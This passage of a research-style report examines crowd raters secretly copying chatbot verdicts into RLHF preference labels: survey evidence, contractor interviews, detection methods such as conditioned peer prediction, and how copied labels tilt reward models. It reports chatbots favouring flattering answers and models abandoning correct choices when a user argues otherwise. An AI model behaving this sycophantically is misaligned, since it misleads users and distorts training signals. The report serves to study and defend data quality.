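A lower estimate appeared in April 2026. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a preprint that found probable AI text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies, but in about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool. It sells access to human respondents, so it has an interest in a low figure, though that doesn't make the figure wrong. The difference between companies suggests that the rate depends heavily on where data collectors recruit,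 and that an average for all crowd workers would be of little use to a particular developer.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026 about what they had seen in their own data. Of the 100 who had run crowdsourcing studies with free-text answers, 44 had observed LLM use. This is a share of researchers, not of responses, so a single suspicious worker in a study of hundreds would be enough for a researcher to be counted. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had run more studies.

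Most of the 44 researchers relied on impressions to identify AI use. An AI-like writing style made 28 of them suspicious, and 28 noticed unusually fast work. Only five had used a detection tool, while nine had learned of it from the workers. Most had expected the problem and taken precautions, usually a warning or an attention check. Of the ten who had taken none, half said they did not know what to do. More than half of the researchers excluded the suspect answers and about a quarter analyzed them separately, but six left at least some in their data with no special treatment.

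These answers are directly relevant to AI feedback because 58 of the 100 experienced researchers had used crowdsourcing to evaluate model outputs and 38 had used it to train models. Respondents had not been told to avoid using generative AI for the survey, and nine of the 155 said they had used it to fill in parts.

### People who rate chatbots for a living

The evidence closest to preference labelling is also the least quantitative. It comes from *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a report for the technology news site 404 Media dated 22 September 2026, which draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. Contractors on one such project read real conversations with ChatGPT, then rate and critique its answers. Some projects involve more than ten thousand people. One contractor said that colleagues use AI "all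 the time" and regularly lose their jobs for it. Another, who had used AI, shared what they said was a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

One of the documents sets rules for contractors who review other people's work. These reviewers may not use AI, including Grammarly and AI translation. They also may not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because "they are not reliable". They must judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and they must not tell people why they suspect them, since that would make AI use easier to hide. The signs they look for include repetitive wording, too many em dashes and very fast work. If a rater only clicks to choose a label, speed is the only one of these signs that would be visible.

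Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI models. A spokesperson told 404 Media that Mercor's contracts "strictly prohibit" using LLMs to complete projects, that the company invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone confirmed to have used AI for a task. The statement supports the contractors' account that bans and removals happen, but it includes no numbers.

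Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies and said they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

*New Scientist* interviewed three other AI trainers under pseudonyms, HuffPost Greece reported in June 2026. "Alice" said every company she had worked for had clear rules and visibly tried to catch offenders, but she did not think they could stop trainers from using AI. She tells the chatbot to avoid its usual giveaways and believes only the most careless people get caught. "Bob" used AI against the rules and was then promoted to a job that required him to find others doing the same. His employer's software took screenshots at random moments, and in them he saw desktop folders whose names revealed their contents and chatbots open in other tabs.

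"Carol" was terrified of losing her income, so she began asking an LLM to check her work against the project's guidelines. After that, it became easier to run everything through one. Hidden assistance can start as an attempt to do the job well, and a rater may not notice when she goes from checking her judgment with an LLM to using the LLM's judgment instead.

A handful of anonymous interviews can't show how often raters use AI without saying so. People who have broken the rules, or caught others breaking them, have more to tell a journalist than people who follow the rules. But the interviews show that some raters have used AI on projects that companies use to train their models, which the studies of summaries and surveys could only suggest.

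### Would raters do the same when they only have to click?

None of these studies measured AI use in preference labels. Nearly all of them looked at written text, where a chatbot saves the most effort and leaves the most traces. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* predicts that workers will use LLMs for multiple-choice questions too, if they are not already doing so, but doesn't measure this. The methods used for text also don't easily transfer to preference labels. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records to look for AI-assisted answers from 928 Prolific participants in 2025, but a rater who only clicks on the better response leaves no keystrokes to analyse. Whether statistical analysis of the clicks can reveal copied verdicts is a separate question.

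Raters' incentive to use AI depends on the task. Workers who admitted using AI in the second EPFL experiment finished in 22% less time than the others, which would raise hourly pay by about 28% for someone who earns a fixed sum per item. AI would save less time on a short comparison like the two beach-date summaries, because the rater has little to read and answers with a click. But comparing two long answers about tax law is mostly reading and checking, which a chatbot can do in seconds.

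Alice's explanation was poor pay and short contracts that end without warning. Pay can't be the whole explanation, since International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* mentions reported rates above $50 an hour on some assignments, and the ICML reviewers were volunteers who risked their own papers. People also turn to chatbots because they are bored, tired or afraid of making mistakes. The threat of dismissal discourages this, but only weakly if an answer copied from a chatbot looks like any other.

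The number of detected cases is a lower bound on AI use only when false alarms are rare, as they were at ICML. Estimates from classifiers can be too high or too low. Even an exact count of the raters who use AI would not show how often they copy its judgments, because some consult a chatbot and then decide for themselves, and others use it on only a few items.

The effect of copying depends heavily on how often it happens. In the worked example, random copying on 1% of pairs would remove about 2% of the information the rater's labels add to the model's verdict, a loss most developers could ignore. Copying on a third of pairs would remove about half of that information, and would exceed the 29% threshold above which even a large group of raters can't outvote the model's errors.

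## Can hidden AI use be detected from the labels?

A company that buys preference labels can compare raters with each other, test them on items whose answers it already knows, and watch how they work. These checks are good at catching people who click at random, but much worse at catching someone who copies a competent chatbot, because the copied labels look like the work of a good rater.

### Why the usual checks miss it

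Raters who consult the same chatbot agree with each other more. In the worked example, two unaided raters who are each right 70% of the time choose the same summary on 58% of pairs. If each copies the same model on a random half of their pairs, they agree on 70.5%, and if they copy it on every pair, they always agree. A collector who treats agreement as a sign of careful work would therefore keep the copiers and drop the honest raters. AI suggestions that are provided openly have a similar effect. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers who saw an AI's suggestions moved towards its labels.

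Gold questions, which are items with known answers, don't help much either. Copying the model raises the rater's accuracy on these items from 70% towards the model's 80%, so a bonus for accuracy rewards copying.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that paying people to check AI answers gets more expensive as AI improves. In their model, an AI assistant is wrong with probability p, and a worker can either submit its answer untouched or check it for mistakes. Checking improves the submitted answer only when the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong once in 100 items, a worker has to check about 100 answers to correct one, so the reward for one more correct answer has to cover all that checking. Payments proportional to accuracy must therefore grow at least as fast as 1/p to keep workers checking. More elaborate payment rules, including gold questions, random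 spot checks and bonuses for agreeing with other workers, might slow this growth but can't stop it.

Their solution is to mix in "sentinel" tasks on which the AI fails, and to pay a bonus for getting those right. A collector who provides the assistant can plant errors in its answers. When the assistance is hidden, the collector has to find items that chatbots get wrong, which Yin and colleagues consider less ideal because it may distort the mix of items. In the worked example, an unaided rater is right on 70% of the pairs the model gets wrong, a rater who copies half the time on 35%, and one who always copies on none. These figures assume that the pairs are no harder for people than the others, and that the rater's chatbot fails on the same ones. The collector must also know the right answers in advance, but preference labels are often collected to find them out.

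### What a click leaves behind

Text detectors have no text to analyze when the rater only chooses A or B. Hidden instructions like ICML's would not help either, because they could only steer the chatbot towards one of the two answers, which an honest rater would also choose about half the time.

AI use is becoming harder to detect even in written answers. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* that existing detectors easily recognised simple AI use but performed near chance against AI agents that imitated one consistent person throughout a survey. The agents still behaved differently from human respondents, and combining several of these differences detected them better than the best text detector did.

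*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) describes a survey about drones, run with 250 people in the summer of 2025, that recorded keystrokes, pasting, tab switches, mouse clicks and time. The best clue to AI use was that someone had copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere. A second rule flagged people who pasted something for every open-ended question. Together with participants' own admissions, these rules caught every response that the researchers suspected after reading all the data. Both rules depend on pasted text, so neither would work on a task where people only choose labels.

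Clues that a clicking task would also produce were much less useful for identifying suspected AI users. These workers switched tabs more often, but many others also switched often, and a rule based on tab switches had an F1 score of only 0.545. F1 penalises both false alarms and missed cases, and a perfect rule scores 1. The number of mouse clicks was almost the same in both groups. Suspected AI users were not faster either, so a manager looking for suspiciously fast work would have missed most of them. Their median time was about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant.

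Xu and Malkin had no independent way of knowing who had used AI, so they could only compare these clues with the pasting and the admissions. They also couldn't tell whether anyone had used AI on the multiple-choice questions. One question tested comprehension of a paragraph, and all three leading chatbots the researchers tried got it right. Only 67% of the suspected AI users answered it correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Some of them had probably used a chatbot for the writing and then clicked through the rest without reading, rather than copying a chatbot's answers.

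Commercial tools also depend on free-text answers. Prolific offers a check for LLM use that looks at 15 behaviours, such as pasting and switching tabs. Haycraft Mee (2026), writing for the company in *Introducing authenticity checks*, claims that 98.7% of the answers the check flagged in internal testing were AI-generated. The check works only on free-text questions, and Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* advises against using it where answers are very short. Appen, a data-labelling company, has a behavioural detector that requires a job with a single text box, and its *Guide to: AI Detector* recommends the detector only for texts of at least 150 words.

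Prolific's separate bot check covers every type of question, but it looks for software operating the browser, so it would miss a rater who reads a chatbot's verdict on her phone and clicks the button herself. Asking her to explain each choice in writing would bring back some of the clues, but it would also give her more reason to use a chatbot.

### One agreement rate, several explanations

Comparing a rater's labels with a chatbot's own verdicts does not show how often she copied. Suppose the two match on 81% of pairs. The agreement formula is c + (1 − c)a, where c is the share of labels she copies and a is how often she would otherwise agree with the chatbot. It gives 81% if she copies half the time and would otherwise agree on 62% of pairs, if she copies 37% of the time and would otherwise agree on 70%, or if she never copies and agrees on 81%. Statisticians call this an identification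 problem. Collecting more labels would measure the 81% more precisely, but it would not show which explanation is right.

Knowing the correct answers is not enough to show whether a rater copies the model. Suppose the collector knows them for a large set of pairs, and finds that the rater agrees with the model on 85% of the pairs the model gets right and 65% of those it gets wrong. A rater who copies half the time in the worked example would produce these figures. So would a rater who never uses AI, if she is right on 85% of the pairs the model gets right and 35% of those it gets wrong. This could easily happen if the same confusing sentences mislead both her and the model.

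To calculate the copying rate, the collector therefore has to know how much the rater's unaided errors overlap with the model's, but it can't observe this overlap when copying is hidden. It could measure the overlap using labels it knows to be unaided, and random assignment is one way to get them.

### Scoring raters without the right answers

Zhang and colleagues score each rater by how much her labels have in common with other people's beyond what an AI model could have supplied. This is a more modest goal than estimating how much copying there is, which they don't attempt.

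They start from peer prediction, a set of techniques for rewarding honest answers when nobody can check them. If two people have both read the same post, it influences both of their answers, so one person's answer should help predict the other's. The answers of a rater who hasn't read the post lack this connection. Peer prediction therefore scores each rater by how well her answers predict those of her peers.

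Counting matches alone would be too easy to exploit. If only 5% of messages are toxic, someone who always answers "not toxic" will match careful peers on most messages without reading any. A method called correlated agreement solves this with a bonus question and a penalty question. The rater gains a point if her answer to the bonus question matches a peer's answer to it. She loses a point if that same answer matches the peer's answer to the penalty question, which is a different question. Someone who always says "not toxic" matches the peer equally often on both questions, so her gains and losses cancel out.

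This method fails when raters copy from the same chatbot. In the worked example, two unaided raters match on 58% of bonus questions and 50% of penalty questions, so they score an average of 8 points per 100 questions. Two raters who copy every answer from the same chatbot match on all the bonus questions and half the penalty questions, so they score 50. Even a copier paired with an unaided rater scores 12, because the chatbot is more accurate than an unaided rater. The copiers' answers do have a common source, but that source is the chatbot's reply, not the careful judgment the collector wanted.

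In Zhang and colleagues' solution, the collector also asks an AI model to label the items, then groups them by its answer. The bonus and penalty questions must come from the same group, so that the AI gave the same answer to both. Any match that comes only from copying that answer will occur on both questions and cancel out.

Suppose the collector's AI has chosen B on six pairs of summaries, and four raters have labelled them.

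| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collector's AI | B | B | B | B | B | B |
| Rater 1, unaided | B | B | B | B | A | A |
| Rater 2, unaided | B | B | B | A | A | A |
| Rater 3, copies | B | B | B | B | B | B |
| Rater 4, copies | B | B | B | B | B | B |

Raters 1 and 2 match on five of the six pairs, or 83%. For the penalty, we compare each of Rater 1's labels with Rater 2's labels on the five other pairs. Of these 30 comparisons, 13 match, or 43%. Rater 1's score against Rater 2 is the difference, 40 points. Both unaided raters disagreed with the AI on pairs 5 and 6, which suggests that they saw something in those pairs that the AI missed.

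Raters 3 and 4 match on every pair, so an ordinary agreement check would show perfect agreement. Their labels also match in all 30 comparisons between different pairs, so their score is 100 minus 100, or zero. Rater 3 matches Rater 2 on half the pairs and in half the comparisons between different pairs, so that score is also zero. The full method repeats this for the pairs on which the AI chose A, compares each rater with randomly chosen peers, and averages the results, weighted by how common each AI answer is.

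When there are more than two possible answers, the method also learns from the data which answers to count as a match. Two answers match if they occur on the same question more often than chance would predict. On a five-point scale, "B is slightly better" and "B is clearly better" might count as a match.

Over many pairs, the unaided raters in the worked example would score about 5 points once the collector conditions on the model's verdicts, down from 8. The other 3 points came from agreement that the model's verdicts could already explain. The remaining score is closely related to conditional information. A rater scored against unaided peers would get about 2.6 points, half the unaided score, if she copied the model's verdicts on a random half of her pairs, and zero if she copied them on every pair.

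### How well the score finds copiers

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. The first contains 3,459 social media comments from August 2021, and five Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each was hateful, offensive or toxic. The second contains 10,461 comparisons between two models' answers, each rated on a five-point scale by two ordinary labelers and two experts recruited through Prolific. Few detection methods have been tested on this second kind of label, which is used to train reward models.

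Nobody knows which of the real labelers had cheated, so the researchers replaced up to 20% of the labelers with simulated cheaters who took every answer from an LLM. They also added some simulated labelers who answered at random and some who gave the most common answer 90% of the time. The LLM answers came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models (Gemma, Phi and Mistral). The collector's labels came from separate runs of the same model.

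They measured success by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen honest rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. A perfect method has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. A method with an AUC below 0.5 ranks cheaters above honest raters more often than not.

On the preference data with GPT-4 cheaters, the conditioned score had an average AUC of 0.85, and none of the four alternatives exceeded 0.70. In the worst tenth of trials, the conditioned score's AUC was 0.77, while the alternatives fell to 0.45 or less. Its advantage was much smaller on the comments, where the best alternative came within 0.02 of it in all three tasks.

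The result for preferences also depends heavily on the cheaters using GPT-4. When they used any other model, an older method called EM did at least as well as the newer one. EM estimates the right answers and each rater's reliability together, and marks down raters who disagree with the emerging consensus.

| Model the cheaters copied (preference data) | Simple agreement | Correlated agreement | EM | Conditioned score |
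|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

A likely explanation is that the weaker models made unusual choices, so labelers who copied them were easier to spot. GPT-4's labels did not stand out. Before any conditioning, they predicted a human labeler's labels better than one expert's labels predicted another's. Today's chatbots are far stronger than any of the five models, so the GPT-4 row, where ordinary methods fail, is probably the best guide to what a collector would face now.

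The collector doesn't need AI labels for every question. In all but one of the combinations the researchers tried, AI labels for half the questions were enough to beat correlated agreement without conditioning.

### What the score cannot see

The method's strongest guarantee covers every possible way of cheating, but it holds only if the collector's AI labels account for almost everything the cheaters' labels share with each other and with the truth. Zhang and colleagues tested this condition by asking each model the same questions three times. After they accounted for one set of a model's answers, the other two sets were still related, so the condition fails on real data.

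A weaker guarantee covers raters who judge some items honestly and copy or guess on the rest, as long as their own view of an item doesn't affect which they do. It requires only that, after accounting for the collector's AI labels, two careful people's answers are more alike than those of two copiers, or of a copier and a careful person. This generally held when the collector and the copiers used the same model, except with GPT-4 on preferences, where two sets of GPT-4 answers were still more alike than two people's. The method still performed well in that case, which is where a collector needs it most, but the theory doesn't explain why.

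The weaker guarantee does not cover raters who blend the chatbot's answers with their own. For example, a rater might answer "yes" whenever either her own answer or the chatbot's is "yes". Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which two raters who both do this score higher than they would by reporting honestly. They consider such strategies complex and impractical, and closer to malice than to laziness. But the trainer who began by asking an LLM to check her work was blending answers in much this way while trying to do the job well.

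The score can also miss selective copying. If the rater in the worked example asks the chatbot only where she would otherwise have tossed a coin, her conditioned score stays at 5 points, because the coin tosses would have been unrelated to her peers' answers. This result is reasonable, since such copying removes no information, but it means that a collector can't use the score to enforce a ban on AI.

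The collector also has to guess which chatbot the raters use. If it conditions on a different one, much of the agreement due to copying can remain. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score for each likely model and keeping the lowest, which worked when the cheaters chose between two models and the collector had labels from both. They say the problem is less serious if every cheater uses a different model, because their answers are then less correlated and EM can pick them out. But Kohli has found strongly correlated errors between models from different companies, which makes this less reassuring.

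The simulated LLM cheaters all copied every answer, which makes them easier to find than a rater who copies only some. The labelers in the preference data averaged about 180 comparisons each. With that many comparisons and one peer for each, chance would typically move an unaided rater's score in the worked example by about 3.5 points, more than the 2.6-point gap between her score and that of a rater who copies half the time. More peers would reduce the noise, but a collector would probably need well over a thousand comparisons from each rater to tell the two apart with any confidence.

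Even with an AUC of 0.85, a cheater outscores an honest rater in about one of every seven random pairings of the two. Some honest people will score badly because they had difficult items or have unusual tastes. Dismissing raters for low scores could therefore remove minority opinions that a developer may particularly want. Zhang and colleagues also suggest using the distribution of scores to judge a whole dataset, which avoids accusing anyone.

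Later work on peer prediction has not removed these limits. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models without a stronger model to judge them, but its theorems cover a single deceptive participant, not several who collude. Raters who consult the same chatbot produce much the same labels as colluding raters would, even if they have never met.

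Peer prediction also depends on honest peers. If every rater in the worked example copies half the time, every score falls to about 1.3 points. The collector can't tell this apart from honest raters labeling hard items, because their scores would also be equally low.

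## What does a model learn from labels that echo its own judgment?

Suppose copied labels pass the collector's checks and end up in a reward model's training data. Copying changes a label only when the rater would have disagreed with the chatbot. In the worked example, the rater copies the chatbot's answer on half the pairs, which changes 19% of the labels. On 12% of all pairs, the chatbot's correct answer replaces her mistake, and on 7%, its mistake replaces her correct answer. Both kinds of change move the data towards what the chatbot already favours.

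### How copying tilts a reward model

The rule by which most reward models turn the gap between two scores into a predicted preference is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r is an answer's score, the formula is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as likely as possible. For a single pair, A and B, with many labels, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the share of labels for A divided by the share for B. If 70% of unaided raters prefer A, the gap is ln(70/30), or about 0.85 in A's favour.

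Suppose 70% of people prefer A, but the AI always picks B and raters copy it on a random share c of occasions. A's share of the labels drops to 0.7(1 − c), which is less than half once c exceeds about 29%. This is the same threshold above which a large group can't outvote the AI's errors. Above it, the reward model learns that most people prefer B, although most still prefer A.

Random noise has a different effect. The table compares the score gap in A's favour when raters copy the AI, when they toss a coin instead of judging, and when someone swaps their labels at random.

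| Share of labels affected | Copied from the AI | Coin tosses | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 30% | −0.04 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 50% | −0.62 | 0.41 | 0 |

Labels chosen by coin toss favour neither answer, so they can shrink A's lead but never reverse it. Swapping labels reverses the lead only if more than half are swapped.

Models can learn a surprising amount from labels with random errors. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, flipped 40% of a set of preference labels and then restored the correct label on a fifth of the pairs, leaving about a third of the labels wrong. A small model trained on these labels to write positive film reviews still beat its starting version on 84% of prompts, compared with 96% for a model trained on correct labels. The researchers use the flipped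 labels to stand in for an AI's verdicts, but a real AI's mistakes follow patterns. They also warn that adding a few human labels to many AI labels does not generally remove the AI's biases, which an experiment with random flips can't test.

The 29% threshold applies only to a 70% majority. A 55% majority flips once c exceeds 9%, and a unanimous one flips only when c exceeds 50%. Real majorities can be fragile. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

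If the AI also picks A, copying doesn't change which answer wins, but it exaggerates the margin. At c = 0.5, A's share of the labels rises from 70% to 85%, and the gap roughly doubles, from 0.85 to 1.73. The reward model therefore overstates how much people like the answers that both they and the AI favour.

Developers often collect only one label per pair, so a reward model may have no majority label to learn from on any pair. It learns instead from features that recur across many pairs, such as length, tone or the use of lists. If labelers copy the AI's judgments, the value the reward model assigns to a feature shifts toward the AI's preference wherever that preference is consistent.

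*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured several of these preferences by having GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. Some of the questions contained an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" On these, people chose the more flattering answer about half the time, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it roughly 75 to 85% of the time. If raters copied half their labels on such questions from a chatbot that chooses the flattering answer 80% of the time, that answer would get 65% of the labels, and the reward model would learn a preference that people don't have. Newer chatbots may have different preferences, but someone collecting labels can't check for them without knowing that raters are copying.

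Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that reward models magnify small skews in their training labels. They examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train four open reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time. Yet on the rewritten pairs, the reward models' choices about jargon differed from the human majority's more than half the time. Magnification is a plausible explanation, but the reward models were built from language models that may already have favored jargon.

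Reinforcement learning can then enlarge the tilt, because it searches for answers that score highly, whatever the reason for the score. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes this process for labels distorted by raters' working conditions, but as a hypothesis to test, not a finding. A tilt that comes from copying may be especially hard to limit. If raters copied the starting version of the model, the tilt may favor habits that version already has, so the penalty for drifting from it may not help. And if raters consult the newly trained model in the next round, its verdicts could be tilted further in the same direction.

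### Would the usual check notice?

Developers commonly test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which it scores the preferred answer higher. In *Aligning to Illusions*, which also reports the experiment on choice blindness, Wenbin Wu of Cambridge's business school tested how well accuracy reveals bad labels.

For that experiment, Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific to compare pairs of chatbot answers. Each person judged 20 pairs and had to justify some of the choices on a separate page. For four of the 20 pairs, the page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their choice. They failed to object in 91% of these 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 people never objected.

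One participant judged two explanations of why Lucifer is known as the morning star and picked one that mentioned the planet Venus. The next page showed the other in its place, which claims that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". People justified the substituted answer like this in 21% of the swapped trials. In another 35%, their reasons still fitted the answer they had originally chosen, so failing to object doesn't always mean that someone's preference has changed. Most of the rest gave reasons too vague to match to either answer. The page also showed only one answer, whereas professional raters often keep both in view. Still, the result suggests that people collecting labels can't count on raters to notice when a recorded preference isn't theirs.

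Wu also tried a similar trick on 15 language models. Nine almost always detected the error when Wu calmly told them they had chosen the other answer. But when Wu correctly stated their choice and then argued for the other answer, the typical model switched to it 91% of the time. A rater who tells a chatbot which answer she likes before asking for its view may therefore get her own opinion back.

To test how bad labels affect training, Wu then trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons from a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The smaller model had 86 million parameters and the larger had two billion. Wu measured the strength of the reward signal by the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved this gap in the smaller model, and swapping about 33%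 halved it in the larger one.

Accuracy fell little until half the labels were swapped. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped. At 50%, where the labels contain no information about people's preferences, it fell by 17.4 points, to the level of guessing. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern, since random swaps shrink the gap between two answers long before they change which one is ahead, and accuracy depends only on which is ahead.

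The effect also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu swapped the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, the smaller reward model's preference changed on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the labels on the clearest 30%.

Wu next used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 chatbot answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on unswapped labels then scored the chosen answers. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the selection helped, and at 50% it was no better than picking at random. The corrupted reward model still gave its chosen answers higher scores when it had more to choose from. That doesn't show the answers were improving, because the highest score among 64 answers can't be lower than the highest among the first 32. The final scores also came from a reward model, so they measure agreement with that model and not directly with people.

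Wu's swapped labels favour no particular kind of answer, while copied labels all favour the chatbot's choices. The experiments therefore test how insensitive accuracy, the usual metric, is to swapped labels, but they don't test the effects of copying. Accuracy could be even more misleading with copied labels. If the raters who copied the chatbot also labelled the held-out pairs, a reward model would gain accuracy by learning the chatbot's preferences.

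### Models trained openly on AI labels

Models trained only on AI verdicts often don't turn out badly, which suggests that such verdicts aren't inherently bad for training. Developers call this approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The main early comparison between RLAIF and human feedback is now mostly of historical interest.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used Google's PaLM 2 Large to label pairs of answers, then trained a much smaller model on those labels. They trained a second copy of the smaller model on human labels for the same tasks. Human evaluators preferred summaries of Reddit posts by the model trained on AI labels to those of the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human labels. In helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Evaluators had no clear preference between the two trained models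 on either task. In a third task, they judged 88% of the answers from the model trained on AI labels harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels.

Some of the improvement in the summaries came from length. Adjusted for length, the two trained models' win rates against the starting model were 59% and 61%, still about equal.

A model can also improve by learning from its own judgments. Lee and colleagues replaced the large labeller with one the same size as the model in training. Its labels matched human ones on only 63% of summary pairs, compared with 78% for the large labeller. Evaluators still preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, not significantly less often than when the large labeller was used. In another test, the starting model graded its own answers from 1 to 10 during training, with no preference labels, and evaluators preferred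 the result 66% of the time.

Adding AI labels to human ones didn't help, but there was no clear sign that it hurt. A model trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. This is some evidence against the idea that AI labels make a human dataset worse. However, this dataset kept the human labels, whereas a rater who copies an AI's label replaces her own, so her judgment is lost.

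More recent comparisons are less favourable to AI labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, trained models on labels from GPT-4o, from people, and from mixtures of the two. In one mixture, people labelled a random 6 to 7% of the pairs. In another, people labelled pairs that GPT-4o was most likely to have labelled wrongly. To find these pairs, the researchers trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and looked for cases where its scores favoured GPT-4o's choice only slightly or not at all. The table shows how often each trained model beat the starting model, so 50% means no improvement.

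| Source of the labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o, with likely mistakes checked by people | 58.1% | 62.3% |

GPT-4o's labels were almost as useful as people's on summaries, as in the Google study, but produced no improvement on dialogue. Another AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged these comparisons, so human judges might have produced different figures.

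The last row fits the account of copying above. Human labels were most useful on the pairs where people were likely to contradict the AI, and those are the labels that change when a rater copies. But a few human corrections can evidently have little effect among many AI labels unless they get extra weight. Xu and colleagues normally counted each human label several times and set aside doubtful AI labels. In a test on the dialogue data, the reward model initially predicted 75.0% of held-out preferences correctly. After five rounds of human corrections, this rose to 87.7% with those measures and only 75.8% without them.

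*Skywork-Reward-V2*, the most successful project to mix human and AI labels, also relied on people to guide the AI. It collected 40 million preference pairs and trained on 26 million of them. People checked a small set, and language models labelled others after seeing similar pairs that people had judged. Software then filtered the remaining millions without human help. One of the project's reward models, with eight billion parameters, averaged 79.3 on seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model the paper listed, which had 70 billion. This shows that mostly automatic labelling can produce excellent reward models, but not what purely human labels would have achieved. Some of the human labels may also have been made with AI help, since annotators could consult chatbots as long as they did not rely on them entirely.

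How well an AI labels also depends on the prompt. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, agreed with people on 60% of pairs about harmlessness when asked which answer was better, and on 82% when it scored each answer separately. RLAIF researchers can test several prompts and keep the best, but a rater in a hurry will probably paste both answers into a model and ask which is better.

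### Why a model can improve and still keep its mistakes

These results are compatible with the information argument. A language model can often recognise better answers than it usually writes. Training it on its own verdicts teaches it to write more of the answers it already judges to be good, so its writing improves without any new information about what people want.

This kind of improvement has a limit. If a model wrongly rates flattering answers higher, training it on its own judgments will make it more flattering. Xu and colleagues saw something like this limit when they ran their procedure on the dialogue data without human corrections. After the reward model had trained on its own filtered labels for five rounds, its accuracy had risen only from 75.0% to 75.7%.

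According to the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, AI feedback replaces the probability that a human prefers an answer with an AI's estimate of it, so the result depends on how well the two match. They seem to match well on summaries and less well on open-ended dialogue. Average win rates can hide the difference, because a model that improves on most prompts will win most comparisons even if it gets worse wherever people would have corrected it.

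Copied labels raise a different concern from model collapse, the gradual loss of variety when each generation of a model learns to write from the previous generation's text. A phrase that appears in one text per million has about a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a million texts, and a model trained only on that sample may never produce it. More rare material disappears with each generation. A preference label only records which of two answers won, so it contains no text to imitate, and in RLHF the answers usually come from a model even when the rater is honest. Repeatedly rewarding one chatbot's taste could also make a model's writing less varied, but by favoring certain kinds of answers rather than by omitting rare text from the training data. The risk of collapse is more direct when developers pay people to write example answers and those people submit a chatbot's answers instead.

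There appears to be no published experiment that trains a model on human preference labels partly copied from that same model. The closest evidence comes from studies that swap labels at random, use only AI labels, or openly mix human and AI labels. A direct test would start with labels known to have been made without AI help and replace a growing share of them with the starting model's labels. After training, people working without AI help would compare the resulting models, and their ratings would be reported separately for prompts on which people and the starting model had disagreed. If the mechanism described here is right, most of the harm should appear on those prompts.

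## How do people judge when they are openly shown an AI's suggestion?

Researchers can't watch a rater consult a chatbot privately, but they can show her an AI's answer and see what she does with it. Some experiments compare people who saw a suggestion with people who saw none, and others compare the effects of right and wrong suggestions. These experiments measure how much the advice changes raters' judgments, but not how often raters look for it on their own.

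### An experiment with suggested labels

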